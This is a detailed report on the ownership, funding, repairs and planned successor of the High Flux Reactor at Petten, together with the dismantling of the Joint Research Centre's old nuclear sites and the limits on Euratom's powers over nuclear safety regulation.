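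Isotope production is a very different business from materials testing because hospitals need deliveries every week, while a utility may order one graphite campaign in a decade. Demand for reactor research weakened as reactor orders declined, while medical imaging grew. Other isotope suppliers then left the market. France's Osiris reactor closed in 2015, and Canada's NRU reactor stopped routine production of molybdenum-99 in 2016.

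The HFR now has eight facilities for making molybdenum-99, three in the core and five at the poolside. Two more in the core make isotopes for treatment, chiefly lutetium-177, which doctors use against prostate cancer and other tumours. A pneumatic tube moves samples in and out to make holmium-166. The operators used highly enriched uranium targets for molybdenum-99 until January 2018, long after the reactor itself had stopped using highly enriched fuel.

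In its 2025 proposal for the reactor's current programme, the European Commission credits the HFR with supplying isotopes for more than 65 per cent of the 10 million diagnoses a year in Europe that use them. That would be about 18,000 a day. The Commission also estimates that 25,000 patients a day worldwide depend on isotopes from Petten. The two figures are compatible if the HFR exports a good part of its output. The Commission's figure of more than 40 million patient doses between 2020 and 2023 is less reliable. It attributes them to 991 full-power days at 30,000 doses a day, which gives only about 30 million. The total exceeds 40 million only if one counts every calendar day, including those when the reactor was shut down.

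The HFR has continued materials research alongside isotope production. In December 2023 it finished irradiating aluminium samples for the Jules Horowitz reactor, a French materials-testing reactor under construction at Cadarache. The irradiation lasted 1,764 full-power days, one of the longest in the HFR's history. The Commission is contributing 6 per cent of the Jules Horowitz project. A new Dutch reactor at Petten, PALLAS, is to take over the isotope production.

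## Who owns, runs and pays for the High Flux Reactor, from 1961 to 2026

The Netherlands and Euratom signed a 99-year agreement on Petten on 25 July 1961, a few months before the High Flux Reactor's first chain reaction. The Dutch put the reactor at Euratom's disposal, and the Commission promised to build the necessary facilities and buy further equipment so that the Community could make "optimum use" of them.

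Euratom still owns the reactor, but a Dutch state company now runs it, holds its licence, sells its isotopes and decides when to repair it. The Netherlands supplies almost all the public money. The Commission gave up control in stages over more than forty years.

### What "owner" means at Petten

The Commission has described its relationship to the reactor in several ways. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) on the current research programme describes the reactor as an installation "put at the disposal of" Euratom, and a few pages later describes the Commission as the reactor's "owner". The *Commission Staff Working Paper* (2011) covering 2009 describes the reactor as "managed by" one of the JRC's institutes, although by then NRG both ran it and held the licence.

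The legal basis is a lease that the two sides signed on 31 October 1962 to carry out the agreement. An earlier Commission proposal, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Proposed Council Decision on a supplementary research programme* (2003), gives its French name, *bail emphytéotique*, and describes it as conferring a right in rem. Such a right attaches to the property itself, so it holds against everyone, including a later buyer of the land, whereas an ordinary tenant has a claim only against the landlord. The leaseholder can generally use the property and build on it much as an owner would until the term ends, when everything goes back to the landowner. Euratom therefore owns the HFR roughly as a Londoner with a 99-year lease owns a flat. Euratom's own 99-year term ends in 2060 or 2061, depending on whether it runs from the agreement or the lease.

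As owner, Euratom has kept mostly obligations. It will have to pay for dismantling the reactor, and it has few rights beyond a contract with the operator and the management of a research programme that others finance.

### Dutch operators from the start

The reactor's crew always worked for a Dutch employer, though the operator changed its name twice. Reactor Centrum Nederland, which built the HFR, was renamed ECN in 1976. NRG was formed in 1998, when ECN, the Dutch energy research centre, and KEMA, a testing institute of the Dutch electricity industry, merged their nuclear departments. The Commission states that it entrusted the operation of the reactor to NRG in 1967. The date may be right, but NRG did not yet exist under that name.

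The Commission ran ESSOR at Ispra with its own employees but did not do the same at Petten, although Euratom was just as responsible for the reactor there. A shortage of staff may explain the difference, since ESSOR was taking every free post from 1967. Petten also had an experienced Dutch crew already in place.

According to the Commission, the HFR's funding moved from the common programme to a supplementary one in 1971. Other JRC work had begun to move in 1969, and some accounts use that date for Petten as well. In its 2025 staff paper on the reactor, the Commission writes of supplementary programmes "over the last six decades", which is too long by either date. By December 1971, France was ready to see Petten closed, and the reactor needed governments that would pay for it voluntarily.

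### How a supplementary programme comes about

The Commission asks the member states that do nuclear research whether they want to contribute. Those that want to contribute estimate the reactor's cost, subtract the expected income from isotopes and other commercial work, and agree on contributions to cover the rest. The JRC's Board of Governors gives an opinion, the Commission makes a proposal, and the Council must adopt it unanimously. The contributors then pay into the Union's general budget.

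The Netherlands makes the largest contribution, which NRG, the reactor's operator, pays into the Union's budget on behalf of the Dutch state. The JRC pays part of this money back to NRG for running the reactor.

The Council has repeatedly adopted these programmes late. It adopted the programme for 2000 to 2003 on 24 January 2000 and the next one on 19 February 2004, each a few weeks late. It extended the second programme to cover 2007, but only on 26 November of that year. According to a footnote in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2020/960* (2020), the programme for 2016 to 2019 was adopted on 29 May 2017, almost a year and a half after it was supposed to start. The 2020 decision was itself six months late.

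Most of the delay in adopting the current programme came before the Council had a proposal to vote on, which suggests that the unanimity rule was not to blame. The previous programme expired on 31 December 2023. The Board of Governors gave its opinion on the new one on 7 November 2024, and the Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 26 March 2025, nearly fifteen months after the old programme had expired. The Council adopted it eight weeks later, on 22 May. The contributors and the Commission seem to have needed the time before the proposal to settle the terms.

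The Council of the European Union applied its decision retroactively from 1 January 2024 and allowed the new contributions to cover spending from that year. This makes the delays bearable, but during them the operator has to keep the reactor running without knowing when the money will arrive.

### The declaration of 1996

The Council's minutes of 27 June 1996 record a declaration about the HFR that the Commission still cites. It allows the reactor to contribute to Community research "on the basis of adequate financing". The reactor can contribute through competitive research funding or through the sale of irradiation services to the JRC's institutes for their own work.

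The Commission also concludes that it will not contribute to the running costs from its institutional budget, "including any cost for maintenance or repair of the reactor". The quoted part of the declaration does not go quite that far. It sets out how the reactor may earn Community money but leaves open who pays for repairs. The Commission has nevertheless repeated its reading in successive proposals, and the Council has adopted the programmes on that basis. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the adoption of a supplementary research programme* (2009) was blunter, stating that the Commission would "in no case" cover an operating deficit.

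The JRC thus became a customer of its own reactor. A JRC scientist who wants to irradiate steel at Petten needs a research budget to pay for it, much as a scientist from a national laboratory does. This arrangement protects the Community's research budget from the costs of an ageing reactor, but it also leaves the owner with no money of its own to influence how the reactor is used.

### The shutdown of 2002 and the transfer of the licence

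Until 2005 the JRC held the operating licence, so it answered to the Dutch state for the work of NRG's employees. Paul Schaap, an operator at the reactor, had raised concerns about its safety culture, the habits that determine whether staff follow procedures and report mistakes when nobody is checking. His concerns became public early in 2002, and the Dutch environment minister, Jan Pronk, pressed for a shutdown. The JRC stopped the reactor for several weeks, and the IAEA sent a team to review safety at the site.

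The concerns were about NRG's organisation, but the JRC was legally responsible. As licence holder, it could stop the reactor, but it could not train, promote or replace NRG's staff itself and had to work through its contract with the company. The Dutch authorities had to take up the daily conduct of a Dutch company's staff with a department of the European Commission.

NRG took over the licence in February 2005. The dispute probably hastened the transfer, although the reactor also needed a revised licence for its change to low-enriched fuel. From then on, the organisation that employed the crew also had to satisfy the regulator. NRG carries out the safety review that Dutch law requires every ten years, under the same conditions as for a power station. The transfer was clearly an improvement for nuclear safety, but it also took away the JRC's strongest means of control, because as a leaseholder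 the JRC could no longer halt the reactor on its own authority and had to persuade the operator to do so.

### 2008, a year without a programme

After handing over the licence, the Commission tried to hand over its remaining responsibilities for the reactor. The extended programme expired at the end of 2007, and no new one followed in 2008 while the Commission looked for what it called "an independent and more durable legal regime". It had in mind a joint undertaking, a separate legal person that the Euratom Treaty allows the Council to set up for a large nuclear project, with partners who share the costs. Euratom had used this form for JET, the European fusion experiment in England.

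The plan failed because the potential partners did not support it. The Commission's 2009 proposal gives no further reasons, but they probably did not want the share of a reactor almost fifty years old, with its repairs and eventual dismantling, that a joint undertaking would have given them. Contributors to a supplementary programme, by contrast, pay a fixed sum for a few years and can then leave.

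So the Commission went back to the old arrangement, with a programme for 2009 to 2011 that also funded 2008. The Netherlands contributed €16.446 million for 2009, twice what it contributed for each of the next two years, and Belgium also contributed double for 2009. France contributed €300,000 for each of the three years, so it apparently paid nothing for 2008.

### Who decides on repairs and restarts

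In August 2008 NRG's staff found gas bubbles in the primary cooling system and traced them to corrosion in pipework set in concrete beneath the reactor vessel. The reactor stood idle for about six months. In February 2009 the Dutch authorities let NRG restart it for a limited period, on condition that a permanent repair followed. Three months later Canada's NRU reactor broke down, and hospitals around the world ran short of isotopes. NRG shut the HFR for the repair from February to September 2010.

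In its April 2009 proposal, the Commission had still expected the reactor to run at full power for 250 days in 2010, as in a normal year. The contributions were fixed and the Commission had ruled out paying for repairs, so the extra costs fell on the Dutch side.

The reactor was out of service again from November 2012 to June 2013. The following winter, NRG suspended work at its nuclear installations in Petten for several months to deal with safety problems. The lost income left the company short of cash, and in 2014 the Dutch state, rather than the reactor's owner, helped it with a loan of €82 million.

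Recent interruptions have been shorter. The Commission's staff paper gives planned and actual operating days for the last completed programme:

| Year | Full-power days planned | Full-power days achieved | Main reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 262 | 257 | Delays during a long maintenance stop |
| 2021 | 271 | 258 | Faulty equipment before start-up |
| 2022 | 257 | 238 | Leak in a system set in concrete |
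| 2023 | 256 | 238 | Leak in the pool lining; slow replacement of heat exchanger plates |
| Total | 1,046 | 991 | |

The reactor ran on about 95 per cent of its planned days, a good result for its age. Two of the larger faults since 2008 were in parts set in concrete, where staff cannot foresee leaks or easily reach them. In 2022 NRG had to design and install a new system.

In October 2024 the reactor did not restart after routine maintenance because a pipe above the vessel had become deformed. The regulator's announcement, ANVS's *High Flux Reactor at Petten temporarily shut down* (2024), shows how such decisions work now, and it does not mention the JRC. NRG PALLAS told the regulator that it wanted to repair the pipe before restarting. The regulator monitored the repair, and the company discussed the effects on hospitals with Nuclear Medicine Europe, an industry association.

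The Commission's role in these events has mostly been to report on them, often long afterwards. Under the programme for 2009 to 2011, it was to report to the European Parliament and the Council every year before 15 September. It reported on 2009 in July 2011, on 2012 and 2013 in 2016, and on 2014 and 2015 in February 2018. The last two programmes require only one final report each. The report for 2020 to 2023 appeared in September 2025, so members of the European Parliament who relied on it learned of the 2022 leak more than two and a half years after the end of that year.

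### The 2024 to 2027 programme in figures

Of the €26,815,000 for the current programme, the Netherlands was due to pay €5.44 million for 2024 and €6.925 million for each of the other three years, while France pays €150,000 a year. The Commission plans for 250 days at full power each year, or 1,000 in all:

$$\frac{€26{,}815{,}000}{1{,}000\ \text{days}} = €26{,}815\ \text{per day}$$

France's share of this is €600 a day. If the reactor again runs for 5 per cent fewer days than planned, the cost per day will rise to about €28,200.

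This is a long way from the full cost of a day's operation. The contributions only close the gap between the reactor's costs and its commercial income, which goes to the operator. Some of the programme's money also pays for things other than running the reactor, as the European Commission's accounts for 2020 to 2023 show:

| Spending from the 2020–2023 programme | Euros |
|---|---|
| Management of spent fuel | 5,719,000 |
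| Payments into the decommissioning fund | 3,200,000 |
| Support, such as legal advice, and utilities | 2,585,000 |
| JRC staff | 281,000 |
| Remainder | 16,069,000 |
| Total | 27,854,000 |

The remainder, which presumably went mostly to NRG, comes to about €16,200 for each of the 991 days of operation. More than 40% of the contributions paid for fuel, dismantling and overheads, costs that continue for a time after a reactor shuts down permanently.

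The smallest item was the JRC's own staff, on which it spent €281,000 in four years, or about €70,000 a year. In 2009 the Commission put the staff for the whole programme at two people, an administrator and an assistant, both paid for by the programme. The JRC's only task under the programme was to manage it. JRC scientists also work on experiments in the reactor, but other funds pay for that work.

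### The paying states

The list of contributors has varied since 1971, and in this century it has become shorter.

| Programme | Contributors | Total (million euros) | Average per year (million euros) | Dutch share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Netherlands, Germany, France | 38.97 | 9.7 | Not published separately |
| 2009–2011, also covering 2008 | Netherlands, France, Belgium | 34.99 | 8.7 | 94.0% |
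| 2020–2023 | Netherlands, France | 27.85 | 7.0 | 95.7% |
| 2024–2027 | Netherlands, France | 26.82 | 6.7 | 97.8% |

The first row comes from CORDIS's *High Flux Reactor research to supplement FP5*. Contributions have fallen by almost a third from the level in that row, before allowing for inflation. Germany had stopped contributing by 2009, and Belgium, which has its own large test reactor at Mol, by 2020.

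France has stayed in the programmes because it gets use of the reactor in return. Its contribution from 2016 to 2023 included the irradiation of aluminium for its Jules Horowitz reactor, and around €300,000 a year was very good value for almost seven years of space in the core. That irradiation ended in December 2023, and France's payments halved from January 2024. The other parties also benefit from having a second contributor, because the Commission describes a supplementary programme as one that two or more member states finance. If France left, it would be hard to present the HFR as anything but a Dutch reactor under a European lease.

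### An owner without control

There is a good case for the arrangement, which has kept the HFR running for 65 years. One organisation answers to the regulator, employs the crew and decides on repairs, so repairs don't have to be negotiated between Brussels and The Hague. The country that pays has strong reasons to continue, because the jobs, expertise and isotope industry are on its territory. Other member states can use the reactor for particular experiments without supporting it for decades. Ispra had none of these advantages. Its ESSOR reactor in theory had the support of the whole Community, but it lost its purpose in the month it reached full power.

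Euratom bears the liabilities of owning the reactor but lacks an owner's influence over how it is run. Under the current decision, payments stop if NRG, the operator, notifies the Dutch regulator that it is permanently shutting the reactor down, and the decision does not require Euratom's consent. NRG also has a financial reason to favour isotopes, which bring in money each week, over long experiments on reactor steel. The LYRA-10 experiment took eleven years to complete sixteen cycles, mainly because of technical faults and paperwork, but an owner with a budget and a say in the schedule might have pushed for a faster repair.

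The other weakness is dependence on one state. The Dutch state owns the operator, pays almost the whole contribution and, through a separate authority, licenses the reactor. If it stopped contributing, the remaining €150,000 a year would run the HFR for less than six days at the programme's own rate. The arrangement works because Dutch and European interests have largely coincided. It has worked much less well at giving the Community test capacity that it can direct, and the plans for a successor do not repeat it.

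### PALLAS, a successor without Euratom

PALLAS began as a project for private investors. Its promoters withdrew a first tender in 2010 because too few investors came forward, according to *Local Dutch government says "no" to Pallas-reactor*, an article by the Dutch anti-nuclear group Laka. The state and the province of Noord-Holland then shared the cost of a new preparatory phase. The state eventually took over the whole project, and in 2023 it decided to finance it in full.

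Acting as competition authority, the Commission approved the Dutch plan to invest €2 billion of state aid in the new Pallas reactor, as World Nuclear News reported in *EU approves Dutch state aid for Pallas*. That is about 75 times the budget of the current four-year HFR programme. NRG PALLAS, not Euratom, will own Pallas, and the Dutch health minister holds all the company's shares on behalf of the state.

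Construction of the Pallas reactor officially started in September 2025 (Kraev, *Construction Officially Launched For Pallas Research Reactor In Petten*, 2025). The Dutch health ministry's progress report (Directoraat Generaal Curatieve Zorg, *Derde voortgangsrapportage PALLAS-nieuwbouwprogramma*, 2026) still gives 2032 for the start of commercial operation, but much of its detail suggests a later date. Reviewers had approved about a third of the design packages by the end of 2025. NRG PALLAS expected to finish the detailed design about six months after the planned date of June 2026, and it had postponed the first concrete for the reactor building. Both delays affect the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project can finish. Nine days after the progress report, the health minister told parliament that the company expected to complete the design in June 2026 (Ministerie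 van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, *Pallas-reactorproject*, 2026). The progress report is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and explains the delay.

Canadian CANDU power reactors can now make lutetium-177 after a fairly small investment, which has pushed down prices and taken part of NRG PALLAS's market. In response, the company is studying whether to raise the power of the new PALLAS reactor from 25 to 30 megawatts. This might improve the quality of some isotopes but could delay the project further. Even at 30 megawatts, PALLAS would have two thirds of the HFR's power. It is primarily an isotope reactor, but its operators also plan to do nuclear research there.

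Opponents have challenged both the building permit and the nuclear licence in court. In November 2025 the Raad van State, the highest Dutch administrative court, told the municipality to better justify the permit's treatment of nitrogen emissions, but did not stop the work. Greenpeace, Laka, the environmental group WISE and a Petten resident appealed against the nuclear licence, which ANVS had granted in February 2023. They dispute the need for the reactor, its safety and the completeness of the environmental study. The court set its judgment for 28 October 2026, according to the notice in the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 202301756/1/R4* (2026).

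The HFR has no fixed closing date. The operator's website (NRG PALLAS, *PALLAS Programme*) puts the end of its useful life at around 2030, two years before the government expects PALLAS to replace it. Customers are still booking experiments. In April 2026 the operator began a second round of graphite tests for Kairos Power, an American company developing small reactors (NRG PALLAS, 2026). The current supplementary programme funds operation only until the end of 2027. To keep the HFR running until PALLAS opens, the contributors will need either another programme from January 2028, with the agreement of all 27 governments, or another way to pay.

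## Dismantling the old nuclear facilities, from 1999 to 2026

The HFR still runs, but most of Ispra's nuclear facilities had stopped by 1999. In March of that year the Commission told the European Parliament and the Council how it meant to dismantle the JRC's obsolete installations and deal with their waste. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)181* (2024), a progress report covering 2022, the work will last into the 2040s at Ispra and until 2060 at Karlsruhe and Geel.

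### What an owner owes after the last experiment

A reactor that has stopped is still a nuclear installation. It needs a licence, guards, ventilation and radiation monitoring, and somebody has to pay for these every year until the regulator agrees that no significant hazard remains.

The fuel comes out first because it contains most of the radioactivity. Operators of working reactors also have to get rid of spent fuel, so the HFR gives an idea of the cost. In 2009 its operator sent 59 fuel elements and 7 control rods to COVRA, the Dutch organisation that stores radioactive waste. The supplementary programme spent €1.74 million on spent fuel that year, according to the European Commission's *Accompanying document to the Report "Operation of the High Flux Reactor"* (2011).

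Workers next treat the waste from decades of operation. They measure what is in each drum, crush the drums that can be crushed (supercompaction) and set other waste in cement (grouting). At Ispra some old waste is mixed with bitumen and buried, so the Joint Research Centre (JRC) has to dig it up before treating it. Workers cut up the reactor itself only after the old waste has been treated, and the cutting produces more waste. The JRC's *About NDWM programme* calls the intended result a "green field".

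The European Commission wants to send the waste to the member states' own disposal facilities, but Italy has no national repository, and the Netherlands plans to keep its waste in buildings for at least a century before burying it. The JRC could therefore finish dismantling Ispra and still have to guard drums of stored waste.

As with a working reactor, the JRC needs the national regulator's permission for each step.

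### A programme of four decades

The programme covers more than 100 projects. JRC staff manage it and contractors do most of the physical work. The programme has three overlapping phases: building or repairing the plants that treat waste, treating the waste already there, and dismantling the installations.

The JRC updated its estimates of dismantling costs in 2002 and asked a consortium of outside companies to check them. The consortium approved the strategy but put the cost 13 per cent higher, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. In 2004 the European Commission expected dismantling at Petten, Geel and Karlsruhe to start no earlier than 2015, and possibly in 2025 or later. All three sites still had working nuclear facilities in 2022.

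| Site | Nuclear facilities | Progress reported for 2022 | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ispra | Mostly shut | 346 tonnes of waste and material treated; about 1,000 drums moved to a new store; no reactor dismantled | 2040s |
| Karlsruhe | In use | More than 70 per cent of a planned campaign to dismantle old glove boxes (sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material) | 2060 |
| Geel | In use | Small dismantling projects; contracts to return some nuclear material to its country of origin | 2060 |
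| Petten | HFR in use | Contract for removing old waste; dismantling plan under discussion | Not fixed |

Over ten years, staff at Karlsruhe cleared an average of more than 20 tonnes of material a year for disposal as ordinary waste after finding it to be clean. This is much cheaper than storing it as radioactive waste.

The Commission's 2024 report puts the total cost for Ispra at €926 million. It also gives totals of €1,358 million for four reactors at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and €1,220 million for two at Bohunice in Slovakia, both old power stations that the EU is helping to dismantle. Cleaning up Ispra, which never had a power station, will cost about two thirds as much as dismantling the four Bulgarian reactors.

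The comparison is rough, since wages differ and the estimates may not cover the same things. But research sites are difficult to dismantle. The Bulgarian and Slovak reactors are of the same type, so the Bulgarians could use Slovak equipment and know-how to decontaminate theirs and finished sooner. Ispra has one-off machines and several decades of mixed waste, so experience with one installation is less useful for the next.

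### Late, but apparently under budget

The programme has moved slowly. The ESSOR reactor shut down in 1983, but the JRC did not apply for permission to dismantle it until 2022. The Commission's 1982 estimate of 23 million ECU probably covered little more than making the reactor safe to leave standing, which left most of the dismantling for later.

By the end of 2022 the Italian authorities had accepted the environmental study for the dismantling, and the Commission expected the remaining licences between 2023 and 2025. The waste treatment plants had more problems. The contract to build the grouting station had failed. The facility for digging up the bituminised waste was late because the regulator had asked for a wide survey of the ground. Supercompaction was about a year late because the outside plant meant to do it was not running. Each delay holds up later stages, because workers can't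 dismantle a reactor quickly without somewhere to treat the pieces.

The Commission measures progress with a method called earned value. It gives every task a value in euros, normally its planned cost, and adds up the value of the work completed. It then compares this earned value (*EV*) with the value of the work due by that date (*PV*) and with the actual cost (*AC*):

$$\text{schedule index} = \frac{EV}{PV} \qquad \text{cost index} = \frac{EV}{AC}$$

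Ispra is behind schedule, but its completed work has cost less than planned. In a hypothetical project in the same position, the plan calls for €10 million of work by December, and the team has completed work budgeted at €7 million for €6 million. The schedule index is 0.7 (7/10), which is below 1 because the team is late. The cost index is about 1.17 (7/6), which is above 1 because the completed work cost less than planned.

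An outside evaluation in 2024 found the programme financially efficient overall by these indicators, but warned that many costs depend on time, so delays make projects more expensive. Money saved on finished tasks may be spent on extra years of guarding and maintenance. The index also depends on the values that managers assign to tasks. During 2022 the JRC gave more weight to physical work and less to design, licensing and purchasing. This lowered Ispra's earned value, even though no completed work had been undone.

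Auditors have also had doubts about the estimates. In 2024 an internal audit made six recommendations, four of them rated "very important". They concerned the plans for the sites, the cost estimates, the budget's flexibility and the division of responsibilities within the JRC. The JRC has since addressed all of them, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (2025).

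The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published a special report on nuclear dismantling in 2016, but it covered the power stations in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia. The main checks on the JRC's own sites have come from internal auditors, consultants and a standing group of independent experts that advises the JRC. The Commission chose most of these reviewers itself, which is a weakness because the programme's costs are so hard to judge from outside.

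### Regulation 2021/100 and the offer to host states

Until 2021 the programme had its own line in the EU budget. *Council Regulation (Euratom) 2021/100* (2021) then put it under the same rules as the Bulgarian and Slovak programmes. The JRC received €348 million for 2021 to 2027, three quarters of the €466 million total. Bulgaria and Slovakia must pay at least half of their costs in this period, while the Union pays for the JRC's installations because they belong to Euratom.

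In the first two years, the JRC committed €63.1 million through contracts. This was 18 per cent of its seven-year allocation, with 29 per cent of the period gone, which is consistent with a programme delayed more by licences and procurement than by lack of money.

The regulation also includes final disposal of waste deep underground in the JRC's programme, but not in the Bulgarian and Slovak programmes. Euratom's total cost will therefore remain unsettled until the host countries have deep repositories and set a price for using them.

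One option is to transfer the installations to their host states. Under Article 3, the Commission may negotiate the transfer of its nuclear liabilities to a host state. No state has to accept, and any agreement must provide for the Union to pay all the costs of dismantling the installations and storing the waste.

If the sites were transferred to their host states, the Commission would still pay, but it would no longer have to run nuclear demolition sites in four countries. The case for a transfer is that the host state already has a regulator, a waste organisation and often a company that dismantles reactors. EU law also makes the member state ultimately responsible for the safe management of waste on its territory. The state would gain work, as well as control over a site that will remain on its territory anyway.

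A finance minister might still hesitate, because the work may take until 2060 and the estimates have been uncertain enough to worry the JRC's own auditors. If the Union paid a lump sum, the state would want protection against overruns, but if it reimbursed actual costs, the state would have little reason to keep them down. The regulation does not specify which method to use. Its clause on transfers mentions the cost of storing waste but not of burying it, although deep disposal is part of the JRC programme, so negotiators would have to settle who pays for a repository that may open long after the agreement.

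### Ispra-1 goes to Sogin

Only one JRC reactor, Ispra-1, has changed owners so far, and its transfer began before the regulation existed. The 5-megawatt reactor ran until 1973. Italy and the Commission signed an agreement in 2009. Italy's budget law for 2018 assigned the dismantling to Sogin, the state company that is also dismantling the country's four nuclear power stations. The law ratifying the agreement came into force on 22 May 2019, and a deed made Sogin the owner that September.

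The transfer relieved the JRC of a reactor that had stood idle for 46 years and of the duty to dismantle it. The JRC had already removed radioactive metal, debris and sludge from the reactor's pool. Sogin took over the rest, including about 200 cubic metres of pool water, and Sogin's account of the transfer mentions no payment. The 2009 agreement settled responsibility for the radioactive waste at Ispra, where Italy had also done its own research. Italy seems to have taken on the reactor instead of paying its share of the clean-up in cash. If so, Ispra-1 is a poor model for transfers under the regulation, in which the host country would receive money instead of owing it.

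Dismantling remained slow after the change of owner. Sogin first had to examine the site's legal, financial and radiological condition. In February 2021 it began to drain the pool in about 40 batches of 5 cubic metres, and expected to finish by 2024. At the end of 2023 the site held 72 cubic metres of radioactive waste, 67 of them in the lowest category. Sogin needs approval from ISIN, the Italian nuclear regulator, before it can dismantle the reactor.

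The Commission now wants transfers to go faster than that of Ispra-1, which took ten years from agreement to deed. Its proposal of September 2025 would replace Regulation 2021/100 from 2028 and merge the JRC programme with the EU's nuclear safety aid to other countries, with €966 million for both until 2034. The JRC had begun to explore transfers to Italy and the Netherlands, and the Commission proposed that negotiations with host states end within two years of the new regulation entering into force.

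Ministers weakened the deadline in the position they reached on 29 June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (2026). Under this text, talks "may be initiated" within two years, so a host state that prefers to leave the problem with the Commission need not start them. The ministers also did not settle the budget.

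### The High Flux Reactor's decommissioning fund

Petten is the only JRC site where users have been paying in advance for dismantling. Each supplementary programme includes a yearly payment into a decommissioning fund for the HFR. The payment was €400,000 until 2004, when it was doubled because of a new cost assessment. The paying states do not always supply the whole amount. In 2009, interest on the programme's bank account covered €374,000 of the €800,000, and the year's contributions covered the other €426,000.

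The €3.2 million that went into the fund between 2020 and 2023 also works out at €800,000 a year. The rate has apparently stayed the same since 2004, although prices have risen a good deal. If it holds until the current programme ends in 2027, the payments since 2004 will add up to

$$24 \times €0.8\ \text{million} = €19.2\ \text{million}$$

The €19.2 million excludes earlier payments and any interest the fund itself has earned. It is only about 2 per cent of the estimate for Ispra. The HFR should cost much less than Ispra, which has several installations and far more old waste. But the fund would have to be several times larger than these payments to cover even a tenth of the Ispra estimate.

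NRG, as licence holder, writes the dismantling plan and has sent an updated version to the Dutch regulator. The JRC, as owner, is discussing with NRG how to organise the work and what it will cost. Their interests differ, because a company that expects someone else to pay has less reason to look for the cheapest method.

If the fund falls short, the Union's budget will most likely have to cover the difference. Regulation 2021/100 lists dismantling the HFR among the JRC's tasks, and the European Commission confirms that the regulation applies in its 2025 proposal for the reactor's current programme. The French and Dutch contributions stop at a permanent shutdown, so the fund will lose its regular income just as the large bills begin.

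All 27 member states would then share the cost of dismantling a reactor that most of them chose not to support while it was running. The Dutch could reply that they paid nearly all the public money for its operation, and that hospitals across Europe used the isotopes. But the income from those isotopes went to the operator, and no published rule requires the operator to set any of it aside for the owner's dismantling costs. A transfer to the Netherlands would change who does the work, but the Union would still pay for it under both the current regulation and its proposed successor.

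## What national nuclear regulators get from the Joint Research Centre, from 2002 to 2026

The JRC supplies national regulators with analysis, software, training and advice, which they are not obliged to use. The limits on its role date from a lawsuit in which the Commission tried to establish how far Euratom's powers over nuclear safety went.

### A lawsuit about a declaration

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, obliges its parties to license, inspect and assess their nuclear power stations. Organisations like Euratom may join, but they must declare which of the convention's subjects fall within their powers. In December 1998 the Council approved Euratom's accession with a very short declaration that listed two powers shared with the member states: radiation protection, and informing the public and neighbouring countries in an emergency. The Commission thought this left out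 most of Euratom's powers and took the Council to court.

The Commission argued that the radiation risk from operating reactors fell within Euratom's powers, but it did not claim that Euratom could license reactors. The Council replied that the member states had kept all powers over nuclear installations. The Euratom Treaty gives the Council's position some support, because it has a chapter on protecting people from radiation but none on the safety of power stations.

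In *Commission v Council* (Case C-29/99, 2002), the European Court of Justice ruled mostly in the Commission's favour. It reasoned that protecting people from radiation requires controlling its sources, so it refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between public health and the safety of installations. It then went through the Convention on Nuclear Safety article by article.

| Subject in the convention | What Euratom may do |
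|---|---|
| Licensing systems | Pass laws on an authorisation system that the member states must apply, but not authorise any installation itself |
| Safety assessment | Make recommendations, and check the states' radiation monitoring |
| Emergency plans | Require member states to draw them up |
| Siting | Give an opinion on waste disposal plans that could contaminate another member state |
| Design, construction and operation | Recommend ways to harmonise national rules |

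Design and operation are the subjects on which Ispra spent most of its test money, and there the Commission can only recommend.

Article 34 of the treaty gives the Commission one stronger power, over "particularly dangerous experiments". A state that plans such experiments must first ask for the Commission's opinion on its extra safety measures, and it needs the Commission's assent if the effects could reach another member state. The article does not cover ordinary power stations, and in 1995 the Commission decided that it did not cover French nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific.

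### The directives of 2009 and 2014

Early in 2003 the Commission proposed a safety directive that would have let it check the work of national authorities, but several governments blocked the proposal. The Council of the European Union adopted a directive in 2009 that calls national responsibility the "fundamental principle" of nuclear safety regulation. The directive requires each state to assess its own system every ten years and invite foreign experts to review it. The preamble describes these reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit".

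After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Council of the European Union tightened the rules in *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014). The design of any reactor that gets its first construction licence after 14 August 2014 must aim to avoid releases that come too early for the emergency services to act, or that are too large for anyone to limit the protective measures in area or time. For older reactors, this objective is only a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements, which leaves much to the national regulator's judgment.

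The clause on outside expertise could let national regulators draw on the JRC, although the preamble mentions technical support organisations and not the JRC. The preamble repeats the Council's 2007 position that decisions on safety measures and supervision "remain solely with the operators and national authorities". States had been due to report to the Commission every three years, but the 2014 amendment required only one more report, in 2020. The Commission published its second and last progress report in April 2022, according to its *Nuclear safety* page.

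A legal study, *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe*, suggests that the court's case law may have given Euratom a new reason to exist. That is a fair description of Euratom's role in legislation, but the Community still has no reactor inspectors. The inspectors it sends to nuclear sites check that nobody has diverted nuclear material and that states monitor radiation properly.

### The clearinghouse at Petten

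Operators have to report unusual events, such as a stuck valve or a pump that failed to start. A regulator that supervises one or two reactors sees few of these, so it can learn more from failures abroad than from those at home. Since 2008 the JRC has collected and analysed such reports at Petten for a network called the European Clearinghouse. Bieth, Zerger and Heitsch, in *The European Clearinghouse for NPP Operating Experience Feedback operated by EC-JRC*, trace the idea to a 2006 conference in Germany and to the American regulator's example, which already had such an office. Setting one up was harder in Europe because its regulators work in many languages and legal systems and supervise very different reactors.

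Seventeen national authorities, including those of Switzerland and Ukraine, and four technical support organisations now belong to the network, according to the Joint Research Centre's (JRC's) *EU Clearinghouse on operating experience*. The network decides what the JRC works on. Its steering committee approves the yearly programme and must approve each report before the JRC formally distributes it.

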